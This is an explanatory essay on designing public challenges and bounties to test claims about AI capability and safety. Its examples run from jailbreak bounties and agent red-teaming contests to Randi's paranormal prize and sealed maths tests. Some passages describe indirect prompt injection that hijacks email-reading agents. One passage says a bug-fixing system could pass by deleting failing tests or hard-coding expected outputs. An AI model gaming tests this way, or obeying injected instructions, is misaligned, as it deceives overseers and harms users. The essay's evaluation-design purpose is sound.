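# Designing public challenges and bounties to test claims about AI capability and safety

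## What a public challenge can test, and who plays which part

A public challenge is an open offer of money to anyone who can show that a stated claim about an AI system is true or false. The claim may concern capability ("no model can solve this puzzle") or safety ("nobody can get past this filter"). Private individuals, AI companies, trade bodies and government institutes have all made or funded such offers. An offer that pays people for finding faults is usually called a bounty.

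In one small challenge, the programmer who blogs as vjeux offered $10,000 for an AI system that beats Gambonanza, a turn-based video game inspired by chess, with no prior knowledge of the game and no human help once play begins. The system may see only the pixels on the screen and act only through the mouse. To claim the prize, an entrant emails vjeux a screenshot of the win screen, the prompts, the code and a record of the run. vjeux, the sole judge, reads the material and pays "if I believe that it follows the rules".

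The challenger is the person or organization that issues the offer and puts up the prize. The claimant asserts the claim being tested, and entrants are the people or teams who try to win. An adjudicator decides whether an entry meets the pass rule, the written condition for winning that is fixed before the test. Some challenges also have an escrow holder, an outside party that keeps the money and releases it only on stated conditions. In the Gambonanza challenge, vjeux is both challenger and adjudicator, and there is no escrow holder. The claimant is whichever entrant asserts that an AI system can finish the game unaided.

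### Three set-ups

In the Gambonanza challenge, vjeux is offering to pay for proof that a system can do something. vjeux is a mild sceptic who wants to "motivate people" and would presumably be pleased to lose the money. Other challengers have more at stake. In 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin, in *INVERT A BINARY TREE*, offered $10,000 against his own claim that "no AI will EVER solve" a short programming puzzle. If an entrant had won, he would have lost the argument as well as the money.

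A developer can instead pay for proof that its own safeguard fails. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of the company's biological safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its safeguards should block, and it is universal if one method works across a whole set of forbidden questions. Here, a single prompt had to get answers to all five questions in the set from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and turned the bounty into a standing private programme. OpenAI selects the entrants, has them sign a non-disclosure agreement and may grant smaller awards for partial wins "at our discretion". The company is the challenger and, at least by implication, the claimant, because it built the safeguard and would like to be able to say that it works.

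The roles are split among more parties when an outside body tests several developers' systems at once. In the spring of 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest in which entrants attacked AI agents, which are models with tools that let them take actions. According to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the $171,800 in prizes came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An automated panel judged each attack first, and experts from UK AISI and its American counterpart calibrated the panel and heard appeals. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the contest covered 22 models from eight developers, including some not yet released at the time.

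These roles are more separate than in a challenge one man runs from his inbox, but they still overlap. Three of the developers under test paid into the prize pool, and UK AISI both paid and judged. Gray Swan also makes its money by testing models for the same companies. Developers have continued to fund its contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported a $300,000 competition with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

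### What a winner proves

Public challenges are well suited to testing claims of the form "some system can do X". One success proves such a claim, provided the run was genuine and followed the rules, but a lack of successes shows very little. If nobody ever wins vjeux's bounty for beating Gambonanza, it may be because no system can, or because nobody with a good enough system tried.

Taking the prize would prove that an AI system can win the game, but not that it can play as well as a good human. vjeux notes that the game has an element of chance and that a good human can win every time. Because entrants have to document only the winning run, with no count of the losing ones, a system that wins one game in two hundred could take the prize.

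By contrast, one break refutes a claim of the form "nobody can break Y", but no number of failed attacks proves it, because the next attacker may try something new. Taelin's claim that "no AI will EVER" solve the puzzle has the same form and covers all future systems. In the discussion under his own post, he soon conceded that future systems would obviously solve it, since their developers would train them on it. Similarly, a developer whose bounty goes unclaimed can't claim that the safeguard is unbreakable. It can report how many people tried and failed, how skilled they were and how many weeks they spent, which is useful evidence if the numbers are public.

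A prize for a single winner is close to useless for testing a claim about a rate. Suppose a developer claims that a safeguard fails less than 1% of the time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, that chance falls below 5% only when n reaches 299. So supporting the claim at the customary 95% level takes 299 attempts without a failure, drawn at random from the kind of use the claim is about. If the sample contains one failure, the number needed rises to 473.

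GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, has tied a prize to a claim of this kind. It says its detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 50,000 essay-length human texts, and it offers $1,000 to the first person who produces a false positive, defined as a human text of at least 750 words, written in 2020 or earlier, that the detector scores as 75% AI or more. A winner wouldn't disprove the claim, because a rate of 1 in 50,000 allows for some false positives. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 50,000 and entrants tried 250,000 suitable texts, they would find five false positives on average, and the chance of finding none would be under 1%. An absence of winners wouldn't establish the claim either, because nobody counts how many texts entrants tried or how they chose them. By the same formula, establishing it would take about 150,000 randomly chosen texts with no false positives.

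In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a Gray Swan competition on attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once, so the contest refuted any claim that one of them was immune. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

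Dziemian and colleagues call those percentages an upper bound on this kind of vulnerability, not real-world attack frequencies. Entrants chose their own targets (under disguised names) and could switch at will, and a small group of skilled people accounted for a large share of the breaks. Entrants could also see the whole conversation leading up to the attack, which a real attacker mostly can't. But "upper bound" seems too strong, because beginners' attempts lower the average. The success rate also depends on the denominator. Entrants could try an attack freely before asking for a verdict, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging. Successes were 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions.

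### Which claims suit a challenge

Before anyone writes rules, it helps to ask whether people can observe the outcome. Gambonanza has a win screen, but "artificial general intelligence", the phrase that provoked vjeux into making the offer, has no equivalent. Most claims fall between these two. Clubic's *Une start-up promet un million de dollars pour résoudre cinq problèmes scientifiques* describes a total prize of $1 million for AI systems that solve five open problems in materials science. The field lacks the yes-or-no check that mathematics offers, so Discovered Materials, the start-up behind the prize, asked academics to define the problems and the validation criteria beforehand. Three of the problems call for a numerical method, whose output a judge can compare with measurements. The other two call for a theory that explains a phenomenon, so the judge has to decide what counts as an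 explanation.

The test must also be safe to run, at a price someone will pay. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, warned in a report written in 2023 that members of the public hunting for dangerous capabilities might take less care than professional testers, who work in a sealed virtual environment. An entrant trying to show that a model can run a phishing campaign might target real people. To address this risk, according to Kahn, Gray Swan supplies simulated environments and checks whether an agent can escape from them, monitors the agents, and requires a human to steer each one. These safeguards add to the cost of the prizes. Rethink Priorities estimated that a well-resourced trial of a bounty on dangerous capabilities would take up to $500,000 and four months of staff time. Cost alone often makes rate claims impractical to test. For example, few challengers would pay someone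 to verify that humans wrote 150,000 essays.

An unclaimed prize is informative only if people able to win it wanted to enter. Organisers of AI prizes told Rethink Priorities that precise criteria attract more capable people, who will put in the time if they know what counts, while vague criteria deter established researchers. OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022, which had open-ended criteria and an internal panel, attracted 1,500 entries for twenty prizes of $500 in credits, yet one researcher felt that the company learned nothing of value from them. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. The best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Researchers whose careers depend on publishing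 also give up a lot if they sign a secrecy agreement like OpenAI's, which covers both prompts and findings.

### Benchmarks, audits and bug bounties

A claim that fails these tests may still suit another instrument, such as a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks that yields a score without requiring a winner or loser. Benchmarks are better than challenges for measuring how often something happens. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* presents 544 elementary prompts meant to measure whether models get everyday tasks right every time, whereas most tests measure whether they can do a hard thing once.

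A benchmark becomes a challenge when someone offers money for reaching a threshold score. The ARC Prize Foundation offered a grand prize for scoring 85% on its ARC-AGI puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), more than 1,400 teams entered in both 2024 and 2025, and the grand prize went unclaimed each year. The top scores, 53.5% in the first year and 24% on a new version of the puzzles in the second, were more informative than the unclaimed prize, because the prize would also have gone unclaimed if every team had scored zero.

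In an audit, a developer contracts an expert organisation to examine its system. The auditor is paid regardless of what it finds and can be required to examine everything in scope. Entrants in a challenge are paid only if they succeed, so they work on the parts of the system where they expect to win and report nothing about the parts they skip. However, Rethink Priorities points out that testers paid by the organisation they are testing have a conflict of interest, and that contracts and personal ties make an auditor's findings less likely to become public.

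An ordinary software bug bounty looks most like a public challenge, but the stakes are different. The company pays for each valid security flaw according to its severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) lists base payments of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product, and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. Engineers can often patch the flaw, and a valid report doesn't refute any claim by the company, since no company claims that its software is free of bugs. A bounty on a model's safeguards pays for bad behaviour by the model itself, which is harder to repair, and a successful entry contradicts something the developer would like the public to believe.

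### Judging one's own case

That last difference leads to the central difficulty with public challenges, which is that the challenger has money at stake, and often a reputation, and may also be the judge. For example, under the rules of the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile phone operators' trade association GSMA, GSMA may appoint or remove judges and amend the judging criteria at any time without notice, and its decision is final. An entrant who met the published criteria would have no ground for complaint if GSMA later changed them, though nothing in the rules shows that GSMA treated anyone unfairly.

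A challenger can fail an entrant in two ways, which call for different remedies. One is to agree that the entrant won but not pay, perhaps because the money never existed or has been spent. For example, vjeux's Gambonanza offer has no expiry date, and vjeux warns that many years from now there may be no means to pay.

The other is non-recognition, where the challenger denies that anyone has won. This needn't involve bad faith. Taelin allowed entrants to propose new prompts so long as the wording clearly didn't help the AI, and closed his rules with "Common sense applies". One entrant got a correct answer with a prompt that told the model to use two functions. Taelin, who held the $10,000 prize, ruled that this gave away half the solution. The entrant replied that it was no significant help. Both positions are arguable.

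Escrow, in which an outsider holds the prize, protects entrants against non-payment. It helps with non-recognition, where the challenger refuses to accept a winning entry, only if the release conditions also prevent the challenger from deciding who won. If the holder pays whomever the challenger names, the challenger can still reject every entry. Entrants may find it hard to tell the two failures apart, since a challenger who can't afford to pay has a strong incentive to find fault with the entry.

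## Writing the claim and the pass rule

An escrow holder can pay a winner without consulting the challenger only if the pass rule is definite enough for an outsider to apply. Few claims about AI are that definite at first. Suppose a sceptic offers $50,000 to anyone who can show that "AI can do a junior programmer's job". Junior programmers fix bugs, write small features, sit in meetings and ask for help. If a system succeeded at one of these tasks, the sceptic could object that it hadn't done another. So the sceptic first has to pick a part of the job that people can watch a system do, such as fixing reported bugs, and accept that the prize concerns only that part.

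### The parts of a pass rule

The rule has to identify the system under test by more than a product name. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on the same set of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software around a model that feeds it tasks, tools and memory), which lets the model carry forward notes of its own choosing. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra would have won a prize for scoring 85% only with the second harness.

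OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier case of the same effect with an older model. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the more generous harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one. News outlets, including TNW, then compared Astra's 99.9% with an older model's 7.8% without mentioning that the two figures came from different harnesses.

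A challenger should give every entrant the same harness to compare models, but let entrants bring their own to find out whether any AI system can do the job. The sceptic in the programming example wants to know whether any system can do it, so each entrant chooses a harness, registers it with one model version before seeing the tasks, and changes neither until the test is over.

The rules should define permitted help with the same care. Taelin left it to common sense and ended up in a dispute with an entrant. It is safer to list what the system may use (tools, internet access, human input, computing power) and forbid everything else. The list should include computing power because a system with a lot of it can try many solutions and keep the best. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes its prize competition entries, which ran under strict computing limits, from commercial models,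 which did not.

The number of attempts, the time limit and the evidence go together. A rule that allows one run per task, and obliges the entrant to hand over the log of every run, closes the gap in vjeux's Gambonanza rules, which ignore losing runs. For the bug-fixing prize, the whole pass rule might read:

> The adjudicator draws 20 bug reports at random from the agreed pool. The registered system gets one run of up to four hours on each bug, with the listed tools, no internet access and no human input. A fix succeeds if all the project's automated tests pass, including the one written for that bug. The entrant submits the complete log of every run. The entrant wins with 15 or more successes and otherwise loses. If a power cut or a faulty bug report spoils a run, the adjudicator replaces that bug with the next one on a reserve list.

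The last sentence keeps the parties from having to argue about a spoiled run after they know the score. The rule should also state that a loss means only that this version in this harness fixed fewer than 15 of these 20 bugs, not that AI can't do a junior programmer's job.

### Rules that both sides write

The stage magician James Randi faced a harder drafting problem because his challenge was open to any claimed paranormal power. In 1964 he offered $1,000 to anyone who could prove one, and by 1996 the prize had grown to $1 million. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *The One Million Dollar Paranormal Challenge*, his foundation counted more than 1,000 applicants, none of whom won. One entrant might claim to find water with a stick and another to read babies' minds, so no single pass rule could cover them all. Instead, the challenger and each entrant wrote a rule together.

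The James Randi Educational Foundation's *Application for Status of Claimant* (2011) lays out the procedure in its mature form. The entrant, who was also the claimant, described the ability in 250 words or fewer. The two sides then worked out a protocol, and the foundation could bring in statisticians and magicians or ask for a trial demonstration that didn't count. The form's "primary and most important" rule was that both sides had to agree in advance on what the entrant would demonstrate, within what limits of time and place, and what would count as a positive or negative result. After that, any change to the procedure required an amended agreement signed by everyone concerned.

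The entrant then took a preliminary test, in front of a representative of the foundation, to show whether they were likely to perform as promised. Anyone who passed would go on to a formal test for the money. An entrant who failed had to wait 12 months before applying again and could apply only twice. By 2011 nobody had passed a preliminary test, so the foundation had never held a formal one. The form also separates the pass rule from the larger question of whether the supernatural exists. The foundation would announce that a winner had met the challenge, but wouldn't concede the larger claim.

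Randi wanted results that needed no judge. The rules in force in 1997, which he published under his own name in *The Psychic Challenge*, promised results that would be "self-evident to any observer" and added, "We do not act as judges." He still held to the idea in 2008, when he wrote in New Humanist that nobody could "nearly" win, because the final count settled the matter and "opinions simply don't count". The promise is missing from the 2011 form.

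This is easy enough when the entrant has to find a hidden object. It is harder when a psychic claims to describe a stranger accurately, since people readily see themselves in vague descriptions. For a preliminary test in 2009, the psychologists Richard Wiseman and Christopher French had the medium Patricia Putt write readings for ten masked and gowned strangers. Each stranger saw all ten readings and picked the one that fitted best. The Daily Grail's *Randi's Million Dollar Challenge Fail* reports that she needed five correct picks and got none.

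The volunteers used their judgement, but none of them knew which reading was theirs, and the testers only had to count. The Daily Grail, a website sympathetic to paranormal research, pointed out that nobody had asked the volunteers what they thought of psychics, so a hostile one could have picked a reading that plainly didn't fit. That seems unlikely to explain a score of zero, but the testers could easily have addressed it by recruiting some believers.

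Requiring both sides to agree on the test protects an entrant only once they have agreed. The Daily Grail's *The Myth of James Randi's Million Dollar Challenge* reports that Dick Bierman, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, worked out a year-long experiment with Randi in 1998. Randi said he had to put the proposal to his scientific board, and Bierman heard nothing more. Another entrant, Carina Landin, spent three years getting to a preliminary test, failed it, and then found that the testers hadn't followed the protocol. The astronomer Phil Plait gives the foundation's side in Discover's *Tales of the Million Dollar Challenge*, writing that it negotiated with each entrant until both were satisfied.

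Both accounts can be true. When both sides must sign a rule, neither can impose one, but a side that would rather not hold the test loses nothing by refusing to sign. The challenger, with a million dollars at stake, is more likely than the entrant to prefer no test. The Center for Inquiry's *CFIIG $500,000 Paranormal Challenge Application* (2023), which sets the terms of a similar prize from another sceptics' organization, makes refusing even more attractive to the challenger, because the entrant's ability "shall be considered unproven" if the parties can't agree on a protocol.

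One remedy is for the challenger to publish a default protocol that any entrant may accept as it stands. Randi's foundation took a step toward this in 2015, when, according to The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Randi $1,000,000 paranormal challenge*, it stopped taking applications from the public and promised to publish example protocols so that other people could run the preliminary tests. This is easier for AI challenges than it was for Randi, because their entrants mostly attempt the same task.

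The two-stage design also creates a risk that the terms will change between stages. Under the 2011 rules, the foundation could reopen negotiations at any time before the formal test if it discovered a problem that would prevent a fair one. It had good reason to want this power, since a preliminary test may reveal a way to cheat. But an entrant who has just passed that test must then negotiate with a challenger who is newly afraid of losing. The Center for Inquiry requires a stricter final test, but the parties draft its protocol only after the entrant passes the preliminary one, so nobody knows at the outset what it takes to win. A challenger can avoid this by setting the pass marks for both stages before the first begins, and by allowing later changes only to fix named faults such as leaked test questions.

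### Where to set the pass mark

A pass mark can be bad even when both sides have signed it. In 2004 CSICOP, a committee of sceptics, tested Natasha Demkina, a 17-year-old from Russia who said she could see inside people's bodies. There was no prize, but the written protocol, CSICOP's *Test Design and Procedures for Preliminary Study of Natasha Demkina*, is unusually complete. Seven volunteers stood in a line in mirrored sunglasses. Six had a documented condition, such as a missing appendix or a metal plate in the skull, and one had none of them. Demkina received a card for each condition and circled the number of the volunteer she thought had it. The person running the test didn't know the answers. He would declare that Demkina's abilities deserved further study if she matched five or more conditions, and that the results were "more consistent with chance guessing" if she matched fewer.

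She matched four. The physicist Brian Josephson objected on the University of Cambridge web page *Scientists' unethical use of media for propaganda purposes* (2004) that the odds against guessing four or more of seven are over 50 to 1, and that signing a protocol doesn't make such a result a failure. Demkina made much the same complaint in The Guardian's *Visionary or fortune teller?*, asking why five was a pass when "if I get four, I'm a total failure". The statistician Keith Rennolls considered the risk of failing someone with a real ability. He calculated in a letter to Times Higher Education that someone who could truly diagnose half of all cases had only an even chance of getting four or more out of seven, and that a fair test of such a person needed at least 21 volunteers. By the same method, that person would miss the actual pass mark of five about 77% of the time.

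Andrew Skolnick, who helped to design the test, reasonably answered that Demkina's mother put her accuracy at 100%, and that the test told Demkina exactly what to look for and where (Skolnick 2005, *Natasha Demkina*). Five matches is a generous pass mark for someone who is never wrong, though it would have been severe if the claim had been that she was right half the time.

So the test did count against the claim of perfect accuracy, but the protocol worded the negative result poorly. Four matches were not "more consistent with chance guessing" than with a moderate skill, which might have been reading clues from posture and age, as Wiseman, another of the designers, suggested. Had the protocol defined a negative result as "she did not show the accuracy claimed for her", Josephson would have had much less to object to. It could also have provided for a middle result, as the Center for Inquiry's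 terms do by following an "inconclusive" preliminary test with a second one. However, those terms let the organization decide which results are inconclusive, when they could have specified a range of scores.

The pass rule also had a flaw that neither side seems to have noticed. The protocol required Demkina to match five of the six target conditions, but Wiseman and the critics all spoke of five out of seven, which counts the healthy volunteer as a match. If she had matched four conditions and the healthy volunteer, she would have failed under the protocol's wording and passed under the other reading. It emerged afterwards that the man with the metal plate had also lost his appendix, so one card had two right answers. The protocol had no rule for scoring such a card, but the testers didn't need one because she had chosen neither answer.

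Prize money gives the challenger another reason to set a high threshold. Randi's foundation generally asked for odds of about 1,000 to 1 against chance in the preliminary test and 1 million to 1 in the formal one. Critics complained that a result at 800,000 to 1 would astonish any scientist and still count as a failure. The neurologist Steven Novella, a fellow of the foundation who had run several of its tests, replied in The NESS's *Defending the Million Dollar Challenge* (2013) that at the threshold common in research, a 1 in 20 chance of a fluke, Randi would pay out to about one in twenty applicants. Novella later added, in The NESS (2020), that nobody had passed even the preliminary test, so the case the critics described had never arisen.

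The reply works for the formal test but not for the preliminary one, where no money is paid. Randi partly accepted this in 2008, when he said he would lower the odds to 100 to 1 for the preliminary test and 100,000 to 1 for the formal test. A guesser's chance of passing both would then have been 1 in 10 million, which is still ample protection. Psi Encyclopedia notes that a preliminary test in 2013 nevertheless set a pass mark that a guesser had a 1 in 1,140 chance of reaching.

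Critics also said that the challenge could never detect a small effect. In one common telepathy experiment, guessing gives a success rate of 25%, and supporters report 32%. A researcher told The Daily Grail that it would take 989 trials, or nearly 1,500 hours, to have a 99% chance of showing this difference at odds of 200 to 1. At a million to one, it would take about 2,000 trials. The parapsychologist Dean Radin concluded that the experiment would cost more than the prize. Novella accepted the arithmetic but said it was irrelevant because the challenge was for people who claimed dramatic powers. That seems right, and it applies to AI too, where a claim that one model is a few points better than another is better tested with a benchmark.

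### Lucky winners

The arithmetic behind these disputes is the binomial formula. If a system succeeds at each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent of one another, its chance of at least k successes in n tasks is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks out of n. The case p = 50% is easy to check by counting. Twenty tasks can turn out in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways, all equally likely, and 21,700 of these contain 15 or more successes. So a system that fixes half of all bugs has a 2.1% chance of winning the bug-fixing prize. A system that fixes 80% of them has an 80% chance.

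That may be good enough for a single entrant, but a public challenge attracts many, and the challenger has to pay if any of them gets lucky. With 50 independent entrants at the 50% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.021)^50, or about 65%. The sceptic would probably lose $50,000 to a system that can't do what the prize was meant to test. Requiring the winner to pass a second test of 20 fresh tasks cuts the chance of a lucky win to about 2%.

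| Pass rule | A 50% system passes | An 80% system passes | At least one of 50 entrants at 50% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 2.1% | 80% | 65% |
| 17 of 20 | 0.13% | 41% | 6% |
| 15 of 20, then 15 of 20 fresh tasks | 0.04% | 65% | 2% |
| 30 of 40 | 0.11% | 84% | 5% |
| 70 of 100 | 0.004% | 99.4% | 0.2% |

Raising the mark to 17 makes an undeserved payout less likely, but good systems then fail more often than they pass. The second test has both effects to a lesser degree. Only a larger test reduces both errors, because scores on a long test stay closer to the true rate.

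But a long test for everyone is expensive, because 50 entrants at 100 tasks each means 5,000 runs. A short, easy stage followed by a long one is cheaper. If the pass mark is 13 of 20 in the first stage and 70 of 100 in the second, an 80% system passes both about 96% of the time, and the chance that any of the 50 wins by luck is about 0.03%. About six or seven of the weak entrants would reach the second stage by luck, for a total of fewer than 1,700 runs. This supports Randi's critics on the preliminary test, which is meant to save money on the formal test and doesn't need to be nearly as hard.

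These figures hold only if the tasks are independent, and bug reports may not be. If ten of the 20 bugs come from one project that the system happens to handle well, the test has in effect fewer than 20 independent tasks, and luck plays a larger part. Drawing each bug from a different project helps. Entrants may not be independent either. If most of them run the same model, they will tend to succeed and fail on the same bugs, and the chance of at least one lucky pass is somewhat below 65%. Repeat entries raise that chance because each attempt is another opportunity to pass by luck, so Randi's limit of two applications, a year apart, was a sensible precaution.

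### Flaws that appear only some of the time

Safety bounties face the same problem, because a flaw in a model may appear on one attempt and not on the next. One category in OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* requires an attack to work at least 50% of the time. Suppose an adjudicator applies a rule like that by trying an attack ten times and accepting it if it works at least five times. The adjudicator would wrongly accept an attack with a true success rate of 40% about 37% of the time, and wrongly reject one with a true rate of 60% about 17% of the time.

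With 100 attempts, the 40% attack qualifies about 3% of the time and the 60% attack about 98%. Most attacks can be judged with fewer. An adjudicator could try an attack ten times, accept it if it works seven or more times, and reject it if it works three times or fewer. Otherwise, the adjudicator would make 50 further attempts and accept the attack if at least 25 of those succeed. The middle range of four to six successes is a numerical version of the Center for Inquiry's "inconclusive" result. Under this rule, the 40% attack qualifies about 11% of the time and the 60% attack about 91%, and neither takes more than about 40 attempts on average.

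The rule also has to specify whose attempts count. An entrant who runs three batches of ten with the 40% attack and submits the best has a 75% chance of qualifying. Similarly, a company can rerun a successful attack until it gets a batch that fails to qualify. The adjudicator can prevent both problems by making the attempts, announcing the number beforehand and counting all of them.

### Precise rules and relevant ones

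A rule that an adjudicator can apply by counting may still not measure what the claim is about. An attack that works one time in ten will almost never meet the 50% threshold. Yet if a criminal sends it to 1,000 people whose AI agents read their email, it will hijack about 100 of the agents. The threshold saves the company money by making flaws easy to verify, but it has little to do with how much harm a flaw could cause.

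The bug-fixing prize has the same weakness. Its mechanical wording is "a fix succeeds if all the project's automated tests pass". An adjudicator can apply that in seconds, and neither side can dispute the result. But a system could satisfy it by deleting the tests that fail, or by writing code that recognizes the test's inputs and returns the expected outputs without fixing the bug for other inputs. If the sceptic banned both tricks by name, entrants would look for others.

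A broad wording would be "a fix succeeds if an experienced programmer on the project would accept it". This is closer to what people mean by doing the job, and it covers tricks that nobody has thought of yet. But both sides can exploit it. Experienced programmers reject working code for many reasons, including style, so a sceptic who chooses the reviewer can avoid conceding by picking a fussy one. An entrant can submit fixes that look tidy enough for a busy reviewer to accept without running them.

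The two wordings work better together. A fix would first have to pass the automated tests, run from a clean copy that the system can't alter. Three reviewers would then decide by majority vote only whether the change removes the cause of the reported bug. As in the Putt test, the reviewers should judge blind. The adjudicator can mix the system's fixes with junior programmers' fixes for the same bugs, without saying which are which.

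The human fixes also give the sceptic a basis for setting the pass mark, which the original rule put at 15 without a reason. The claim was that AI can do a junior programmer's job, but nobody had checked how many of the 20 bugs a junior programmer would fix. If the answer is 11, a mark of 15 is unfair to the entrants, and if it is 19, a system could win the prize without being good enough for the job. The sceptic should find out with a trial batch before announcing the mark, because changing it afterwards would look unfair. The reviewers might still reject a good fix, but they wouldn't know whether a machine or a person had written it.

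## Sealing the test and running it

The bug-fixing prize depends on a pool of bug reports and a set of automated tests. A sceptic who kept them on a home computer could swap in harder bugs after seeing which system an entrant had registered. An entrant who saw them early could tune the system to those bugs. Cryptography makes a swap easy to detect. Keeping the bugs secret is harder, because the reports usually have to pass through the computers of the company whose model is being tested.

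### Committing to a hidden text

A challenger can prove that a hidden text stayed the same by publishing its hash. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any text into a short code. With SHA-256, a widely used one, "hello" gives a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code, or to get from a code back to its text except by guessing. The challenger commits to a test in five steps:

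1. Write the questions, the answers and the scoring program into one file.
2. Add a long random string to the file.
3. Compute the hash of the whole file and publish it before the test, somewhere the challenger can't edit later.
4. After the test, publish the file, random string included.
5. Let anyone compute the hash of that file and compare it with the published one. If a single comma has changed, the codes won't match.

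The random string prevents entrants from using the hash to check guesses at the answer. If the file held only one answer, a whole number below a million, an entrant could hash all million candidates in about a second and see which one matched. If the file also contains a random 128-bit string, the entrant has to guess that too, which has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values.

A match proves that the challenger had the file when they published the hash and hasn't changed it since, but not that the answers are right, that the questions are fair, or that the challenger kept the file from a favoured entrant. A dishonest challenger could also publish hashes of several files and later reveal whichever suits them, so the rules have to name a single hash.

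A challenger who is about to lose may refuse to publish the file. Putting the test materials in escrow solves this. The holder checks on receipt that the file matches the hash, then publishes it on a fixed date even if the challenger objects. The holder can also keep a copy of each entrant's registered harness, so that an adjudicator can rerun a disputed test with the software the entrant used. Keeping a copy of the model is harder because most leading models run only on their developers' servers. If a developer withdraws a version, an exact rerun becomes impossible.

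Commitments can also produce a fair draw. If the sceptic picks the 20 bugs, the entrant has only the sceptic's word that the choice was random. Instead, each side can choose a secret number and publish its hash, made with a random string as before. Once both hashes are published, both sides reveal their numbers, and a public program uses the sum to select the bugs. Neither side can control the sum, because each fixed its number before learning the other's. Whoever reveals last can work out the result beforehand and might refuse to reveal, so the rules should treat a refusal as a forfeit.

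### Sealed answers without enforced rules

Mathematicians tried a sealed test of AI, called First Proof, in February 2026. Eleven of them set the problems on 5 February, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Each of the ten questions had come up in an author's own research, and that author had a proof of roughly five pages or less that they hadn't made public (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). The group posted the answers as an encrypted file and released them on 13 February. An encrypted file can serve the same purpose as a hash, and it is more practical because other people already have the text and the organisers only have to release the key.

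The encrypted file could show that the organisers hadn't changed their answers after seeing the entries, but it did little to establish who had solved which problems. The answers were mostly proofs, and a correct proof can look nothing like the author's, so somebody still had to read and judge each entry. Abouzaid and colleagues said at the outset that they had no formal grading scheme and that the set wasn't yet a benchmark. Anyone could take part with any system. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but didn't require them.

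AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, but the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check. It was also hard to tell how much the mathematicians using the systems had guided them. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) notes that nobody could independently confirm that a system had worked without human help. The figure of six is therefore weak evidence of what AI could do on its own.

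The questions were also slightly exposed before the test. Before choosing the ten, the authors had tried about 20 candidates on models from Google and OpenAI. They opted out of letting the companies train on their chats, but by their reading of the terms, Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30, with exceptions that allowed longer. The authors tried to keep their answers private throughout, so a company could have gained at most a head start on the questions.

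### The organisers take over the test

For the second batch, the organisers set up a non-profit foundation and ran and graded the whole test themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They asked the contributing mathematicians not to discuss a candidate problem with any AI system, except through a service that retained no data. Contributors also had to confirm they would do no paid work for AI companies while they took part, or at any time from March to September 2026.

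Each contributor stated in advance how novel the proof was, what strategy it used and how difficult the problem was. This stops contributors from deciding afterwards that a problem was easy. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang estimated a 40–50% chance that an advanced AI system would clearly verify the hardest step of their problem, and no system solved it. Sucharit Sarkar reported that he and his co-authors had solved theirs within a few hours, and all four systems solved it.

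Entrants submitted code, which could call any model publicly available on 28 May. The organisers started a fresh cloud machine for each system, copied in the code and the ten problems, and collected the output when the code finished or 24 hours had passed. Each system got one attempt, with no further interaction. The organisers call the systems' autonomy under these rules "near-guaranteed". The qualifier "near" seems right, because the models ran on their developers' servers, where the organisers couldn't monitor them.

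Thirty mathematicians refereed the 39 solutions, most of them at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Each solution carried a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, in place of the system's name, and went to two or three referees. They rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit for rejection. The first two ratings counted as a pass. If a solution had a mathematical error or gap, the organisers counted the revisions as minor if the referee would trust another mathematician in the field to fix the problem without checking the result.

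The organisers also ruled that a comprehensible and correct proof couldn't be rated below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. This mattered for a geometry problem by Richard Schwartz, which resembled one he had already solved in print. Three systems solved the new problem by adapting his paper, in places line by line, without properly crediting it. The referees thought a journal would probably reject such a submission from a human. But the organisers had decided to test whether AI could produce a correct proof, so all three passed.

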